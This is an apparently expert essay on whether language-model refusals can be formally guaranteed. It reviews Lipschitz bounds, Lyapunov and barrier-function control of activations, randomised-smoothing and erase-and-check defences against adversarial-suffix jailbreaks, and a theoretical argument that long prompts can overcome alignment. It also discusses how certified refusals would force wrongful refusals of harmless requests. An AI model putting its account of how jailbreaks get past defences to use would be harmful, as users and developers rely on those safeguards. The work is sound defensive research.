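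Another approach is to train a model to have a small bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited how much each weight matrix could stretch its input throughout training. A model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained one. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which would certify a radius of 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁴ for a gap of 6.

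The true constant of that model is probably far smaller than the bound, which multiplies the worst case for every component. Newhouse and colleagues found that the model operated far from the worst case, with a largest activation entry of 160 over 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. The bound shows how weak such proofs currently are and is not evidence that the model is fragile.

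Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, propose a gentler constraint. They treat each activation as a prediction from earlier tokens plus noise. For activations that are single numbers, the map from activation to noise has the slope

m = 1 − a × (attention-weighted variance of the earlier values)

where a depends on the weights. When a is positive and m approaches zero, a tiny change in the noise produces a large change in the activation. If a is 0.2 and the variance is 4, for instance, m is 0.2 and the activation changes five times as much as the noise. They add a penalty to training that grows as m approaches zero, and report better robustness to disturbed inputs without a loss of accuracy. The margin concerns the stability of attention in general, so a large one does not certify that a refusal stays a refusal.

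### Sets that a response cannot leave

A Lyapunov function can prove recovery without bounding how much a system amplifies disturbances. It assigns each state a number that never rises as the system runs. The potential V of the double well is a Lyapunov function because it changes at the rate −(x − x³)², which is never positive. A state that starts in the right-hand valley, below the top of the hump, therefore can't cross it.

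A related idea is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. In the double well, the states from 0.58 upwards form such a set. At 0.58 the rule moves the state upwards at a rate of 0.385, so an adversary who can push downwards with a force of up to 0.38, and vary it at will, cannot get the state out. This is a much stronger guarantee than any number of successful recoveries could provide.

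No set of unfinished refusals is exactly invariant under ordinary sampling. At any temperature above zero, every token has a positive probability, so the model could take back any unfinished refusal and give a harmful answer if the length limit leaves room, though the chance may be tiny.

An approximate guarantee is possible. If every prefix in a set has at most a probability e of leaving it at the next token, a response that starts in the set stays there for n tokens with a probability of at least (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a million, at most 0.05% of responses would leave within 500 tokens. This guarantee is hard to establish because the bound must hold for every prefix in the set, including ones that nobody has sampled.

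Many programs truncate sampling, for example by drawing only from the ten most likely tokens. All other tokens then have zero probability, so an invariant set of refusals could exist. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found harmful continuations that remain possible after truncation. Their method searches the tree of possible responses, starting with branches whose activations point in a harmful direction. It multiplies the token probabilities along each branch, then adds the resulting probabilities for the branches that a checker marks as harmful. Since the search can only miss harmful branches, the sum never exceeds the true probability of harm.

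Four experiments tested the method on Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B at five temperatures, with sampling restricted to the top 10 or top 20 tokens. In 38 of the 40 settings, the method gave a lower bound above zero on the probability of a harmful response, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of about 1,000 tokens produced no harmful responses in any setting.

These bounds prove that exact invariance fails in those settings, but they do not show that the models are dangerous. An event with a probability of 10⁻³⁴ will never happen in practice. But the true probabilities could be much higher, since ordinary sampling only gave upper limits of 4% to 28%. In at least three experiments, the checker only searched for listed terms, so it would have counted a refusal that mentioned one of them.

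A program outside the model can create an invariant set by blocking every token that would take the text out of it. The guarantee then depends on the program's test for harmful text, and the model needs no basin of its own. Engineers who use language models to help run physical systems divide the work in a similar way. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of this field, Du and Chan (2026) describe the language model as a slow supervisor that sets goals while a fast, certified controller keeps the system stable. They treat the model's errors as disturbances that are probably small, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

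### Control with a safety margin

A controller can also act on the activations. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, published in October 2026, treat depth as continuous time. The state consists of the activations of all the tokens, which move on the surface of an ellipsoid. A score h₀ measures how toxic the last token's activation is, and γ is the highest score allowed. The clearance is

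h = γ − h₀

An earlier controller kept h from falling below zero but allowed it to come arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues want h to stay above a margin ε, and to return to a target h_c if it falls below that. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the state nears the margin. One of their choices is

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε))

The controller adds a push to the first token's activation, which affects the last token through attention. It chooses the smallest change to the planned push that enforces

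V' ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c))

where V' is the rate at which V changes and β sets how fast the clearance must recover. In their simulation ε is 0.1, h_c is 0.3 and β is 2. A clearance of 0.2 must then rise at a rate of at least 0.115, and at 0.3 it no longer has to rise.

Under their theorem, the clearance never falls below the lower of its starting value and h_c. The state must start above the margin, with its clearance not falling too fast, or already rising if it is below the target. The guarantee lasts only while the state stays in a region where the controller can influence the score. This requires that the score be smooth and not flat there, and that for any direction, some push on the first token can move the last token that way.

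That last condition, called surjectivity, needs checking for each trained model. An earlier result showed that at any given state, it holds for almost every choice of attention weights. But the weights for which it fails can differ from state to state. Similarly, at any fixed x, x − θ is nonzero for almost every θ, but for every θ it is zero at x = θ. A trained model could therefore satisfy the condition at nearly all states and fail at one that its trajectories pass through.

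The simulations used two tokens on a circle and a single attention head. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for the earlier controller. No trial crossed the threshold, but 1.3% breached the margin, even without a disturbance. The breaches are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the controller acts continuously, whereas a computer updates it in steps.

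The added clearance took much more effort, averaging 24.2 for the new controller compared with 0.43 for the earlier one. Under an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1, 18% of 40 trials crossed the threshold with the new controller and 55% with the earlier one. At size 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%.

Singh and colleagues show that a controller can give a system an attracting safe region with a known margin, provided someone has a reliable score for what is safe. They make no claims about deployed language models, and their equations leave out sampling, separate layers and the rule that tokens attend only to earlier text.

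### A theorem about hallucination basins

*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, April 2026) presents a theorem that would establish basins in the model itself. It defines a basin as a ball around the average activation for uninformative prompts, such as a single common word. According to the theorem, if attention is nearly uniform in every layer, an activation inside the ball at one layer lands inside a smaller ball at the next. An activation that entered the basin would keep approaching its centre, and the model would lose the information that distinguishes prompts.

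The proof bounds how much a layer stretches distances from the centre by

α = L_N (1 + L_A + L_F)

where L_N, L_A and L_F are the local Lipschitz constants of normalisation, attention and the feed-forward network. There is also a small term for attention that is not quite uniform. The ball shrinks if α is below 1. The proof assumes that L_N is below 1, then states that one can choose the ball's radius and the attention threshold to make α less than 1 as well.

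That step does not follow. If L_N is 0.9, for example, L_A and L_F together must be less than 0.11. Shrinking the ball lowers the constants only to their values at the centre, which may still be too high. The theorem therefore assumes the contraction it is meant to prove.

The formula also assumes that the model normalises the sum of the residual stream and the layer's additions. The Llama and Qwen models that Cherukuri and Varshney tested instead normalise the input to each component, not the sum. This removes the factor L_N, so the bound becomes 1 + L_A + L_F, which is never below 1. A layer could still contract if its additions oppose the difference between two activations, but this argument could not prove it.

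The assumption of near-uniform attention is also doubtful. It holds trivially for a one-token prompt, because there is nothing else to attend to, but in longer texts attention heads often put most of their weight on a few positions, commonly including the first. The assumption may therefore fit the prompts used to locate the centre better than it fits a detailed request.

Most of the experiments do not measure contraction directly. Cherukuri and Varshney report a basin in 15 of 24 combinations of model and test set, judging mainly by how well distance from an average activation separated factual answers from hallucinated ones. They found none in the four summarisation tests. In three models the separation on one question set was perfect by layer 1 or 3, which suggests the two groups differed in wording, since the models had done little processing by then. A separate measurement in Llama 3.2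 1B did track whether activations escaped after entering the basin, but a theorem about real models would need its assumptions checked at every layer.

### Guarantees about text

Users normally change a model's prompt, not its activations, so a certificate that covers prompt changes would be more useful. Most attempts adapt randomised smoothing, which came from image classification. This method classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the original input cannot affect enough copies to reverse the result. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that this takes tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input, and that a generative model also needs a classifier to turn its responses into votes.

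An early version for chat models was *SmoothLLM* (2023), which randomly changed characters in the prompt. If each copy independently resists an attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies resist is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), for t from N/2 to N

With α at 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%. The proof obtained α by assuming that an adversarial suffix (text added to the end of a request) always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

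Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate of attacks fell exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero. For one type of attack on Llama 2 they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives 4.4% at six changed characters and never falls below 1.3%. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that attacks succeed at most a fraction ε of the time after k changes.

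In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, the program changes 24 of a prompt's 240 characters, the suffix is 100 characters long, k is 6 and ε is 0.05. Each copy then has at least about a 0.93 probability of resisting, and at least half of ten copies resist more than 99.99% of the time. The arithmetic is sound, but the result is only a forecast about familiar attacks, because ε comes from past attacks and they assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. An attacker who searched for suffixes that survive random changes could make the true ε much larger.

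A proof for any attacker has to make no assumption about how the altered tokens work. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, attempt this by hiding a random part of the user's message from each copy. If an attacker replaces r of N tokens and each copy keeps k, the chance that a copy contains none of the replacements is

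ρ = C(N − r, k)/C(N, k)

Under their theorem, a refusal is safe if its lead in the vote exceeds 1 − 2ρ, but the condition derived in the proof is a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ).

A simple case shows that the stated condition is wrong. Suppose a classifier refuses unless the input contains one particular token, in which case it always complies. With 70% of tokens kept, replacing one token in the prompt with that token makes it appear in 70% of copies, so the vote flips to compliance. Before the replacement, refusal led by 100 percentage points, far above the 40 that the theorem requires. The condition from the proof would require a lead of more than 140 points, which is impossible.

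The table compares the radii that Cheng and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B with the largest radii their proof can support, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered prompts. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | Most replacements the proof covers | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
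| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |

The defence may still work well in practice. With 70% of tokens kept, it cut the success rate of one strong attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. But this was measured on known attacks, and the proof covers more than a single token only if the model loses much of its ability.

Erase-and-check, another method from 2023, rests on a simpler argument, which is sound. A program deletes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a harm checker on every version. It refuses the prompt if the checker flags any version. If the checker flags a harmful request on its own, the program must also refuse that request followed by any suffix of up to d tokens, because one of the versions checked is the original request.

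The guarantee does not cover rewordings or requests that the checker misses. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, attacks got past erase-and-check 12% to 14% of the time. Erase-and-check also becomes impractical if the added tokens can be anywhere, since there are about 2.1 million ways to delete five tokens from a 50-token prompt. Checking many versions of a prompt also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, checking 21 versions of a harmless prompt leads to a refusal 19% of the time.

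### Can a long enough prompt always succeed?

Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argued that no training method that leaves some probability of bad behaviour can protect a model against every prompt. They describe the model's text as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one with a small weight. A prompt that resembles the bad component's writing is evidence that this component is producing the text, so the model gives that component more weight.

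If each sentence of the prompt adds β to the log-odds of the bad component, then after n sentences

log-odds = ln(w/(1 − w)) + nβ

With w at one in a million and β at 0.5, the odds are even after 28 sentences, and the bad component has a 99% share after 37. Making w a thousand times smaller adds only 14 sentences to each figure. In this model, the depth of a refusal is the length of the prompt needed to overcome it, and training increases that length slowly.

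The conclusion depends on β staying above some positive value however long the prompt gets. A chat model can learn that text from a user is not evidence about how the assistant behaves, and then further sentences would have little effect. The developer can also limit the length of prompts or add a filter outside the mixture. Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out a guarantee against prompts of unlimited length, but not against short ones.

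### What a certificate would leave open, and what depth would cost

It is hard to tell from a bound on activations which prompts can exceed it. Replacing a word moves the activation by a distance that depends on the word and its context. If every possible replacement moves it farther than the certified radius, the certificate is correct but covers no other prompt. Even a large radius might not help, because a small edit can move the activation a long way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, too many to check one by one.

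A certified refusal label would not guarantee harmless content. Some of the harmful responses that Nazeri and colleagues found began with a warning or disclaimer and then supplied what the user had asked for. A classifier that uses only the opening might label these responses refusals, and a proof that the label cannot change would then certify harmful responses as refusals. The margin in Singh and colleagues' method has the same weakness. It has to be larger than the score's maximum error, η, and there is no known limit on η when the score measures harm as people judge it.

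Certifying refusal over a wide range of prompts would also force a model to refuse harmless ones. "How do I build a bomb?" and "How do I defuse a bomb?" differ by one word. If a certificate guarantees refusal of the first question under any one-word change, the model must refuse the second. A radius of 15 tokens would allow every word of a short request to change, so the model would have to refuse every request of that length.

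A deep basin has a similar drawback even without a certificate. If a model wrongly refuses a nurse's question about overdoses as dangerous, the nurse may explain why they are asking. A refusal deep enough to withstand any explanation would also withstand the nurse's. A developer who tried to correct such refusals by steering would need to steer more strongly, which is more likely to damage the rest of the response.
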